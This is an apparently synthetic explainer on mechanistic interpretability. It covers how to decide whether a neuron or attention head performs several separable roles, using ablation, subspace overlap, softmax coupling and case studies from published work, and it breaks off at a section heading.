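# Splitting a neuron or attention head that does several jobs into separate roles

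## Neurons, attention heads and what makes two roles separate

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and neurons, which process the information at a single token. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what these parts compute.

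Many neurons and attention heads have several jobs, which makes them harder to study. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists examples from earlier research. Some neurons respond to both academic citations and Korean text. "Successor heads" turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but they also help form acronyms, copy text and make greater-than comparisons. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) sorts the heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still used in research, into one class each. It notes that one head in the "negative name movers" class also scores high as an induction head, the kind that continues a pattern seen earlier in the text.

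Researchers are interested in splitting a head that does several jobs because deleting the whole head to remove one behaviour also removes the others, and a label based on one task will be wrong for the rest.

A component is an architectural part of a network, either a neuron, an attention head or a whole MLP block (a layer of neurons). A role is one job that a component does, with its own triggering condition and effect. A component with two or more unrelated roles is polyfunctional, which most papers call polysemantic.

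### What a neuron and a head compute

At every token position a transformer keeps a vector of *d* numbers, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back in, so the stream is always the sum of the original token embedding and everything the earlier layers have written. In GPT-2 small *d* is 768, and in large models it can be in the tens of thousands. The individual coordinates have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, and all the matrices that read from or write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The meaningful units are directions and the subspaces they span.

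An MLP block acts on one position at a time. Its output for a stream vector *x* is a sum over neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \varphi(r_i\cdot x)\,w_i$$

Neuron *i* measures how far *x* points along its reading direction $r_i$ and passes that number through a nonlinear function φ (one common choice sets negative values to zero). It then multiplies its writing direction $w_i$ by the result and adds the product to the stream. A block typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). Many newer models use gated neurons, which have two reading directions but still only one writing direction.

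A head has more to it. Its output at position *i* is

$$h(x)_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

The QK circuit, $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, gives each pair of tokens a score, using a query at the current position and a key at an earlier one. The softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials, so the attention weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. The OV circuit, $W_OW_V$, determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to and writes into the residual stream.

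Induction heads show how the QK and OV circuits do different jobs. Given "Aunt Sally … Aunt", an induction head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and raises the probability that "Sally" comes next. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes this using features, which are properties of the input that the network represents as directions. The QK circuit matches "this token is X" with "the token before this one was X", and the OV circuit turns "this is Y" into "say Y".

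A head's QK and OV matrices are both $d \times d$, but each factors through only $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions, so its rank cannot exceed $d_{\text{head}}$. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) notes this limit for the QK matrix, and it also holds for OV. A head therefore reads from and writes to small subspaces of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is 64, a head can write along up to 64 independent directions, whereas a neuron can write along only one.

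### Removing a part to see what changes

The basic experiment is ablation, in which a researcher removes part of a network and measures how the network's behaviour changes. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero, and mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs. Researchers use ablations and related measurements to identify a task circuit, the set of components that causally matter for one task.

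In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) score every component on each of 1,000 prompts by its estimated effect on the answer and keep the highest-scoring ones, such as the top tenth. The components that recur in at least half of the prompts form the task circuit. Li and Subramani then set that circuit to zero and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, because removing any large part of a network does some harm. Analyzing individual neurons involves far more components, since their models have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

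A task circuit either includes a component or leaves it out, so two tasks that use quite different directions inside one head will both have that head in their circuits. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) similarly points out that ablating a head that serves several functions disrupts them all, so the experimenter learns that the head is important but not what for.

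An ablation that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to change one induction behaviour. They suspect that when some heads stop attending, heads in later layers take over. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect.

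### One writing direction against many

Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite orthogonal, which is called superposition. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that superposition is useful because features are sparse, meaning only a small fraction are active at once. If two features are each active on one token in a hundred, independently, both are active on one token in ten thousand, so a slight overlap between their directions rarely causes a problem.

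For a neuron, having several roles is nearly the same as being in superposition. If a neuron fires for both citations and Korean text, the vector it adds to the residual stream has the same direction in both cases and differs at most in length. Later layers can distinguish the two cases only by also reading something else, such as a second neuron that fires for Korean but not for citations.

A head, by contrast, can write information about citations along one direction and about Korean along another at right angles to it, so a later layer that reads only the second direction picks up nothing of the first. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting attention heads, states that a head, unlike a neuron, can be polysemantic without superposition. A head with 64 dimensions has room for eight unrelated roles of eight dimensions each, with no overlap.

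The rule about neurons has two known exceptions, both from small models that Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained to keep few neurons active. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe a neuron that fired for "it's", for "and/" and for "many of" or "some of", with no other neuron active to distinguish these cases. The model still made sensible predictions for each because the residual stream carried the missing information. In the other experiment, the researchers cut off the residual stream so that only the neurons' output got through. One neuron then fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy". The model predicted words like "was" or "had" after a weak signal and "acy" after a strong one. So a neuron's meanings can be distinguished by context or magnitude as well as by other neurons. However, the neuron can still write along only one direction,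 and distinguishing meanings by magnitude appeared only in a model whose performance was severely limited by the loss of the residual stream.

The head's advantage is limited, because two roles can be orthogonal to each other within a head and still share directions with what other heads write to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with 64 output dimensions each, or 9,216 in total, but its stream has only 768, so heads in different layers must overlap. Heads in a single layer also overlap in practice. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that the combined output of an attention layer has an effective dimension of only about 60 percent of the available space, against about 90 percent for MLP outputs. Luger and colleagues studied a head with three clearly distinct behaviours but could not say whether superposition was involved.

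The reverse problem, called attention superposition, is one behaviour spread over several heads, none of which carries it alone. Anthropic's 2024 notes describe a toy model in which two heads learned to imitate five, provided each of the five target behaviours moved only a little information. The two heads packed these behaviours into a regular geometric arrangement. Evidence from real language models is statistical so far. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer, built from many simple units. When they tied each unit to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same accuracy. In a different replacement, built by He and colleagues, about a quarter of the units were spread across several heads. But Luger and colleagues, writing a year later, know of no confirmed example in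 a real model of a behaviour that is hard to make out in any one head but clear when a few heads are viewed together. The statistics make it likely that such cases exist. A piece cut cleanly out of one head may therefore be only part of a role, with the rest in other heads.

### When two roles count as separate

Separability is a causal property. Two roles of a component are separable if removing either one leaves the other's effect unchanged. Sometimes only one of the two can be removed without changing the other's effect.

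Two roles in a head are easiest to separate when they use disjoint subspaces, with the queries, keys and outputs for role A at right angles to those for role B. Projecting A's directions out of the head then removes A without affecting B, apart from an effect of the softmax discussed below.

Roles may also share part of their mechanism, which makes them harder to separate. Elhage and colleagues found an example in one-layer models. Suppose one head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" by attending back to "keep" from either "in" or "at". The OV circuit receives only "keep", so it writes the same vector in both cases, and that vector raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues call these bugs and report that they are common.

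The two roles are separable by the causal definition as long as "in" and "at" have distinct query directions. If the direction for "in" is deleted, the head still completes "keep … at bay" exactly as before, including the spurious "mind". Deleting the shared key direction would destroy both roles. In general, partly shared roles are separable if each depends on something the other does not use. A neuron's roles are always partly shared, because they all use the same writing direction even though their triggers can be orthogonal on the reading side.

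What looks like several roles may be one general mechanism applied to different-looking inputs. This is probably true of some roles in successor heads. Going from "Monday" to "Tuesday" and from "1" to "2" plausibly follows a single rule, "next item in the sequence", whereas forming acronyms is a different role. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose key matrix projects features that are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream close together, so inside that head they are no longer distinct and can't be removed one at a time.

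Being able to remove one behavior without affecting others does not show that it is a separate role. If we delete the direction for "Sally" from what an induction head reads, the head stops copying that name but still copies every other name as well as before. Copying "Sally" is still not a separate role, because the head copies all names by the same rule. Two roles are separate only if one can be removed without the other and no single rule covers the triggers and effects of both. The second requirement causes most of the disagreement because it depends on how well one can describe the rule.

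Roles can also be separate in how a head chooses where to attend (its QK side) but shared in what information it moves. Kamath and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two independent matches contribute to the attention score. One is between "Mary" on the query side and "token after Mary" on the key side, and the other is between "name of an aunt or uncle" on both sides. The crossed combinations contribute little. The QK side therefore holds two distinct interactions, but both lead to the same copying of "Sue". Jermyn and colleagues found the reverse in groups of learned units that take almost the same mixture of heads, and so share an attention pattern, but move different information.

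A head's two circuits, which determine where it attends and what it moves, probably need to be analysed together. Jermyn and colleagues tested whether the two are linked by comparing units trained on both with units trained without information about what the head moves. The jointly trained units looked somewhat better in one comparison and substantially better in another, and the researchers concluded that a link is likely. If so, a role is a matched set of query, key and output directions, and a split that gets only the attention or only the output right is incomplete. Grouped-query attention, common in recent models, also makes roles harder to edit. Several heads share key and value weights, so editing one role's key directions in the weights also changes the other heads that share them.

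### Measuring the overlap between roles

To put a number on sharing, let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the orthogonal projections onto the subspaces of two roles, with dimensions *a* and *b*, inside a space of dimension *d*. Their overlap is

$$\text{overlap}(A,B)=\frac{\lVert P_AP_B\rVert_F^2}{\min(a,b)}$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of the product matrix. The result is 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if one contains the other. Yamagiwa and colleagues use the numerator alone, under the name Projection Kernel, to compare the query, key, value and output weights of different heads. *LoRA* (2021), the paper behind a popular method of fine-tuning, uses the normalised form.

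The overlap can be read causally, as the effect that removing one role has on the other. If role A's subspace is projected out of the head, a vector in B's subspace loses, on average, a share $\lVert P_AP_B\rVert_F^2/b$ of its squared length. When the two roles have equal dimension, this share equals the overlap, so at an overlap of 0.25, vectors in B's subspace lose an average of a quarter of their squared length.

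The same 0.25 can arise in very different ways, though. Two eight-dimensional roles might share two directions and be orthogonal in the other six. Or they might share no direction, with all eight tilted at 60 degrees, since the squared cosine of 60 degrees is 0.25. A slanted projection, which removes A while holding B fixed, could work only in the second case. The angles between the subspaces, known as principal angles, distinguish the two cases, and the numerator is the sum of their squared cosines.

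Unrelated roles also overlap by accident. A subspace of dimension *b* chosen uniformly at random favours no direction, so its average projection is the identity matrix times *b/d*, a step that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) works out. The expected numerator is then *ab/d*, and dividing by the smaller dimension leaves

$$\text{chance level}=\frac{\max(a,b)}{d}$$

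For two subspaces of equal dimension *k*, *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) proves that the expected overlap by chance is exactly *k/d*. With *d* = 64 and *k* = 8, that is 0.125. Yamagiwa and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a measured overlap of 0.14 is consistent with chance, while 0.4 is far above it. Chance overlap can be much higher when the dimensions are unequal. Two unrelated roles, one of four dimensions and one of 32, overlap by 0.5 on average.

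Roles of the same head can only write within that head's 64 dimensions, so *d* in the formula should be 64. This gives two eight-dimensional roles a chance level of 0.125. Using the stream's full 768 dimensions would give about 0.01, and overlap due to chance would then look like shared machinery.

Real activations also do not spread evenly over the space available to them. Wang and colleagues report that activations fill only 60 percent of that space in whole attention layers. If the same were true inside a head, the chance level in the example would be nearer 0.21. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn that even the pair of weight types in GPT-2 small closest to their random baseline differs visibly from it in spread, and they would prefer a baseline built from the observed weights.

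### How one softmax couples roles whose weights are separate

Two roles can have zero overlap on every side and still not be independent. Kamath and colleagues write an attention score as a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query feature and a key feature, so role B's terms can be removed without changing role A's. Attention weights can't be separated this way, because the softmax scales them to sum to one across all the keys, so each weight depends on every key's score.

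In a simple example with three keys, role A adds 2 to the score of the first key, role B adds 2 to the score of the second, and neither role changes the score of the third.

| Active roles | Scores | Weight on A's key | Weight on B's key | Weight on the third key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | (2, 0, 0) | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| B alone | (0, 2, 0) | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| A and B | (2, 2, 0) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
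| A and B, with A scoring 5 | (5, 2, 0) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

When B is also active, A's share of the attention falls from 0.79 to 0.47, so the head copies about 40 percent less from A's key, even though A's own weights haven't changed. Someone who ablates B in a context that contains both triggers will see A's effect rise by two thirds and may wrongly conclude that the two roles share directions.

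Comparing scores, or ratios of weights, guards against this. The ratio between the weights on A's key and on the third key is 7.4 with or without B, which shows that A's mechanism is intact. Holding the attention weights fixed also helps, because the rest of the head is then linear and the outputs of the two roles add, as Elhage and colleagues observed. If the triggers never occur in the same context, the coupling never appears.

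In the last row of the table, the coupling may itself be the head's function. A head that scores A's keys higher than B's implements "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B". Removing A then raises the weight on B's key from 0.05 to 0.79, while removing B raises the weight on A's key only from 0.95 to 0.99. The condition for separability therefore fails when A is removed but nearly holds when B is removed.

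Small models do learn to prioritize some tokens over others. *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* reports heads that mostly put all their attention on the highest-ranking token present. When two heads divided the work, they ranked the tokens in opposite orders, so one attended to tokens that the other passed over. Luger and colleagues raise the question of how common this is in large models, which remains open. They note that they have so far examined only one pair of tokens at a time, a method that cannot detect competition among keys.

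## Finding out whether a component has several roles or one general role

Researchers usually first notice a component in one task, where they may not see what else it does. To find out whether it has several roles, they sample its activity across ordinary text, list the recurring behaviours, and look for a single description that covers them all. If they find one and it also holds on new inputs, the component probably has one general role, however varied its inputs look. If they don't, the listed behaviours are candidate roles, each of which must still pass the causal test for separability.

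A behaviour here is only an observed pattern, such as a head attending from the end of a long word to its beginning, and several behaviours can belong to one role.

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis at Anthropic to speed up this kind of survey. They find that what a head does on broad text rarely matches what it appears to do on a narrow task. Sometimes the head also does unrelated things, and sometimes the behaviour seen in the task is one instance of a much broader one. Their case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku include a likely example of each.

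### Sampling ordinary text

In 2023, researchers surveyed one head in a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLP blocks. Earlier work on how the model completes Python documentation had found that the head attended to the previous token at some positions in a prompt and acted as an induction head at others. The researchers drew 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, a mix of web text and code. These gave them about 5 million rows of attention weights, one for each token the head attends from.

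They sorted the rows with simple rules, assigning a row to a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95 percent of it. The most common behaviour was attending to a few preceding tokens. In many other rows the head was inactive, with its attention on the markers that open or close a text. The rules left a large share of the rows unclassified, including about 87 percent of those for two common tokens made of a newline and some indentation. Reading examples suggested that many of these rows followed another pattern, in which the head attends from an indented newline to an earlier one with deeper indentation.

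To check that the behaviours mattered, the researchers wrote prompts for three of them. They then redirected all of the head's attention at the relevant position to the start-of-text token.

| Behaviour | Correct top prediction, before and after | Mean probability of the correct token, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
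| Attending to the previous token | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Redirecting the head's attention at other positions in the same prompts had little effect. The model therefore relies on all three behaviours. But this intervention, like ablating a whole head, can't show whether the three behaviours use different parts of the head. The researchers tried to work out the mechanism but made little progress.

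One can also choose examples by the head's effect on predictions. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) did this for a head in layer 12 of the research model Pythia-1.4B. They took 128 random passages from a large public text collection and, at every position, replaced the head's direct contribution to the prediction with its average. They kept the positions where this made the prediction of the next token worse, and sorted them with explicit rules. For instance, a case counted as succession if the correct next token was the successor of one of the five tokens the head attended to most. It counted as an acronym if the correct token ended in the first letter of the most attended token, as when the head attends to "Defense" and the next token is "OSD".

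Succession accounted for 38.2 percent of the head's total reduction in loss, the measure of prediction error. Acronyms, copying and greater-than comparisons made up about a third, and 28.7 percent came from cases that fit no rule. This method finds only the places where the head helps directly, so it misses anything the head contributes through later layers.

Both surveys left some behaviour unclassified, and how much depends on the list of behaviours as much as on the head. The results of a census of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, reported in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), also depend on the list used. The census sorted attention from about 100,000 positions into a fixed set of operations, leaving out attention sinks, the tokens a head attends to when it has nothing to add. For the median head, the most common operation took less than a quarter of the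 remaining attention. This shows that heads mix operations, but a head with one general rule would also look mixed if the census divided the rule's cases among several operations. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) counted roles by hand and estimated that at least 90 percent of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles.

Surveys of this kind now take little work to start. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, June 2026) announced public HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 open models.

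### A head with three behaviours

The clearest polyfunctional head in the HeadVis study is in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had studied it as one of the heads that track line width. It attends from a newline to the previous newline and, with help from character-counting heads in the layer before, computes the line's width.

On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues saw the head do two more things. The model's tokenizer splits each year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends from the second part of many long words to the first, for example from "ability" to "interpret". Nearly every example they looked at fit one of the three behaviours.

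The newline behaviour is clearly different from the other two. Years and long words are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the head attends from the later piece of a split item to the earlier piece, so both could be described as rejoining what the tokenizer split. Two results count against merging them. When the researchers searched the head for the features closest to a year feature, they found only features about years. They also varied the year in a fixed prompt and found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. A general rule for rejoining split tokens would not obviously be limited to that range.

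The cut-off at 1986 also shows how little a list of behaviours explains. Neither the attention patterns nor the scores for individual feature pairs had revealed it, because those methods explain individual examples. Finding the limit of the rule required a deliberate sweep through the years.

### Why clusters are only a hint

Luger and colleagues also checked whether the three behaviours differ in the head's internal vectors. They collected the query, key and output vectors for the pairs of tokens where the head's output was largest, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They coloured the points by simple rules about the tokens, such as "the attended token is 1 and the next token is a three-digit number". In all three plots, the colours formed separate clusters within the first few components.

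Tokens that look different to a reader can produce nearly identical vectors inside a head. In that case, what seem to be three behaviours would be the same computation. Separate clusters of vectors make this less likely, so they are useful evidence that the head has several roles.

PCA ranks directions by variance, but activations can vary a lot along a direction that has no effect. Suppose a head's keys form two clusters, around (5, 1) and (−5, 1), and all its queries are close to (0, 1). The clusters are ten units apart, but keys in both get a score of about 1, because the queries have almost no component along the direction that separates the clusters.

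PCA can also miss a distinction that affects attention scores. Let the keys be (5, 0.1), (5, −0.1), (−5, 0.1) and (−5, −0.1), and let the query be (0, 50). The scores are then 5 or −5, depending only on the second coordinate, which contributes just 0.04 percent of the keys' variance. A plot of the first principal component would show two clusters separated by the first coordinate, which has no effect on the scores, and would hide the difference in the second. Luger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and use PCA to suggest hypotheses, not to test them.

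One rule can also produce several clusters when its inputs differ enough. An induction head reads and copies different things in English prose and in Python code, so its queries, keys and outputs could each form two clusters even though it follows the same rule in both. The HeadVis plots include only the pairs with the largest outputs, so a role with weak outputs would not appear in them.

The three clusters therefore support the claim that the line width head has three separate roles, but don't prove it. The stronger evidence is that the clusters match token-level rules chosen independently of the PCA, and that few examples fall outside those rules. Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test but have not done it. They would construct three heads with one behaviour each and check whether together they reproduce the original.

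### Looking for one description

Induction shows how much the cases of a single rule can vary. Luger and colleagues found a head that, in a rhyming poem, attends from the end of "gleam" to the newline after "dream". The poem contains no earlier "gleam", so this can't be literal induction. The active feature on the query side is an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and on the key side it is a newline after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the newline as an ordinary induction head would, but its matching is looser. Other heads of this kind match words across languages or pair the first items of two lists. The standard induction score measures attention on literal repeats, so it does not detect these cases.

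The answer selection head is a harder case. Earlier work found that this head, in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, attends to the correct option in a multiple-choice question and copies its label. But in ordinary text, none of the examples with the strongest attention are multiple-choice questions. The head also helps classify the sentiment of a text and helps with dialogues between two speakers. Its query, key and output vectors form one continuous cloud, so PCA doesn't show how to divide them.

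Luger and colleagues lean towards a single role for the head, finding content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. In each example they examined, the OV circuit copied what was stored at the attended token. The features that determine where the head attends differ completely between tasks, and the query feature for multiple choice is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. But the head's key matrix brings nearly orthogonal features close together, and the features it places closest to "correct answer" represent other kinds of relevant content.

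Some features would be close by chance, because a head has few dimensions and the model has a great many features. If ten million features pointed in random directions in a 64-dimensional space, about ten would have a cosine similarity above 0.55 with any given feature. So the important question is whether the close features have something in common, and here they do. For comparison, the same search in the line width head returned only features about years.

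The single-role account is too vague, since "attends to relevant content" would fit almost any attention head. Luger and colleagues say they lack a description exact enough to check against every example, and have only a small sample in which everything fits a loose template. They are not fully convinced themselves. The geometry of the key weights is better evidence than the template, because it depends on the head's weights as well as on a reader's sense of what is relevant, but the researchers examined it for only a few features.

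Work on copy suppression in 2023 tested a much sharper rule. Researchers had described certain heads in GPT-2 small differently in different tasks. In sentences where the model has to name one of two people, these heads lower the probability of the correct name. On repeated text, "anti-induction" heads attend where an induction head would but lower the probability of the token they find there. A single rule covers both behaviors. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the context, the head attends to that token and lowers its probability. Without head 7 in layer 10, for example, the model completes "All's fair in love and" with a second "love".

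To test the rule, the researchers removed everything else the head does. They kept what it moved from an earlier token only if the model was already predicting that token, and then only the part that lowered the token's probability. They then compared how much this changed the model's predictions with how much mean-ablating the whole head changed them. By this measure, copy suppression explains 76.9 percent of what the head does on ordinary text.

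The remaining 23.1 percent could contain a second role, or the rule could be slightly wrong. The researchers did not fully understand the query side, and performance fell significantly when they restricted the head's queries to the directions that most obviously represent predicted tokens. Their measure also gives most weight to tokens that were already likely, so it can miss effects on unlikely ones. Even so, they could test their rule on every example and count its failures, which nobody can yet do for the answer selection head.

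*Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a later reproducibility study, found that general copy suppression also explains why some heads favour a fact the model has learned over a false statement in the prompt. A head can therefore appear to check facts when it suppresses copying whether or not the copied text is true.

### How many roles a successor head has

The four behaviours of the successor head probably reduce to fewer roles. Gould and colleagues trained two linear maps on the vectors the head reads, one to extract a token's position in its sequence and the other to extract which sequence it belongs to. Combining the position of "February" with the sequence of "Monday" should then give "Tuesday". The combined vector always decoded to the right token on held-out pairs, and usually did for Roman numerals, which were not in the training data. Days, months and numbers therefore share a code for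 position, as a single "next item" rule would require.

The greater-than behaviour may follow from the same rule. The head's OV circuit favours items after the successor over items before it, so after "first" it promotes "second" and, to some extent, "third". Anthropic found a similar pattern in an 18-layer model in 2024. Given "1", the head with the strongest succession behaviour mainly promoted "2" but also "3" and "4", and it almost always suppressed tokens earlier in a list.

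Forming acronyms is still a separate role from succession, but the same context can trigger both. For example, "the First Limited Corporation" could lead to either "Second" or "FLC". An experiment that removes one role would have to account for competition between the two in the softmax.

The evidence for a single succession rule is also incomplete. Gould and colleagues found features that track a number's last digit, and by swapping them could often change the head's output, for example making it treat "fifth" as "seventh". Swapping them did not work for days and letters. Applying the head to the recombined vectors also did not always produce the right successor, so the head may use information missing from the shared code.

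Successor heads are common. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that they and copy suppression heads emerge at similar points in training across model sizes. This does not show that all successor heads complete acronyms. Anthropic's replication tested its heads only on ordered sequences and did not determine which contexts they work in.

### Testing a description where its rivals disagree

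A description can fit every example in a sample and still be wrong if a simpler one fits them equally well. Researchers can test the two by constructing inputs for which the descriptions predict different behavior.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, examined whether heads that seem to help a model settle the meaning of ambiguous words have several roles or one general role. In Pythia-14M, a very small model, one head attended from an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb", with an average weight of 0.76. This attention grew during training at about the time the model became better at telling meanings apart. These results suggest, but don't establish, that it is a "disambiguation head".

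But in those sentences, the informative word always came immediately before the noun. When Rivière and Trott inserted "kind of" or "sort of" between the two words, the head attended mainly to "of". It is therefore better described as attending to the previous token, although it did attend more strongly to informative words than to previous tokens in general. A second head in the same layer still attended to the informative word despite the inserted phrase, but this behaviour did not extend to sentences where a verb gave the clue, as in "He swung the bat".

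Disabling these two heads still impaired the model's ability to distinguish meanings more than disabling other heads in the same layer did. So a component can contribute causally to a task without having a role that corresponds to that task. In the larger Pythia-410M, several heads passed all the tests of position and part of speech. Disabling six of the most consistent heads had only a tiny effect, perhaps because other heads do similar work. It is also unknown whether the six heads would attend in the same way in "marinated pork", where nothing is ambiguous.

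Inputs of this kind also helped Luger and colleagues study a head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends mostly between places, people and teams. From "Madrid" it attended to "Messi" and not to "Modrić", although only Modrić had played for Real Madrid. This counts against the obvious guess that the head links teams to their players. The researchers then generated 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98 percent of them, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

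The head's weights explain this result. After subtracting averages, a country's query vector has a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the key vectors of its own cities and +0.01 with those of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head's query and key matrices reverse the sign. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

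The head's behaviour is much harder to interpret on ordinary text. Some of its examples have nothing to do with places, and others involve places from one region with no odd one out. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at that position. A list of behaviours based on tokens alone would not have shown this connection.

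Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts. With the other 51 African countries as replacements, the median was 0.27, well above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so the mismatch accounts for only part of the attention in the original text.

Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated part of what the head does with places, and that this part does not separate cleanly from the rest. It is unknown whether the head has other roles. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that a head that is difficult to interpret may have several roles or may be one part of a computation spread over several heads, and that these two cases are hard to tell apart in language models.

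### When two meanings share a word

A neuron that fires for "bank" in texts about loans and in texts about rivers may be responding only to the word, even though it appears to have two unrelated roles. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much this confound affects the usual evidence for polysemantic neurons.

They compared neuron activations for pairs of sentences in four conditions. The two target words could be the same or different, and so could their meanings. "Bank" in two senses is an example of the same word with different meanings, while "bank" and "lender" are different words with roughly the same meaning. If $M$ is the average similarity of the activations in a condition, the contribution of the word itself is

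$$R=\frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}}-M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{same word, same meaning}}-M_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

A positive ratio means that sharing a word makes activations more alike than sharing a meaning does. Ait Hou and Hwa measured the ratio for 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. It was positive in every layer of every model. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, as the network made more use of context.

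Part of this is unsurprising, because the same word enters the network as the same vector. For GPT-2, the ratio is already 0.71 in the token embeddings, before the first layer. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the first layer amplifies the effect, but the increase is small, and the ratio decreases in their two bidirectional models. Even without amplification, a response to a word inherited from the embeddings can be mistaken for two roles.

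Among pairs of inputs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57 percent shared a word. All the inputs contained ambiguous words, so this figure does not show how many polysemantic neurons are mislabelled. When the researchers corrected a standard polysemanticity score for shared words in GPT-2, between 6.5 and 10.4 percent of the flagged neurons lost the label, which they regard as a lower bound.

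They also ablated neurons to test whether the distinction has causal consequences. The table gives the change in perplexity (higher perplexity means worse predictions) for sentences that use each of a word's two senses.

| Neurons removed from GPT-2 | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Responding alike to both | −0.07 | +0.17 |
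| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result for sense B is convincing, but the result for sense A is less so because removing random neurons changed perplexity slightly more, in the opposite direction.

The confound extends to attention heads, whose outputs show the same order of similarities in every layer of the models tested. It also affects sparse autoencoders, which are trained dictionaries that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions. Between 18 and 36 percent of the dictionary features active for an ambiguous word responded alike to both of its senses, and a dictionary four times larger did no better.

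Ait Hou and Hwa recommend checking whether a feature's strongest examples share a word and, if they do, testing whether the feature distinguishes the word's senses. Synonyms provide a further check. If a neuron that fires for both kinds of "bank" also fires for "lender" and "riverside", the word alone can't explain its response, and the two meanings may be separate roles. If it fires for neither synonym, the simpler description is that it detects the word "bank".

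## Comparing the components that different tasks use

Researchers can choose several tasks, find the components each task depends on, and see which components more than one task uses. Surveys of ordinary text work in the other direction, starting from one component and looking for its roles. A head that matters for both arithmetic and keeping track of people's names may have two roles, or one role that both tasks need. Software can compare tasks this way for every component in a model, but the comparison covers only the tasks that someone thought to test.

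### From pairs of prompts to a circuit for each task

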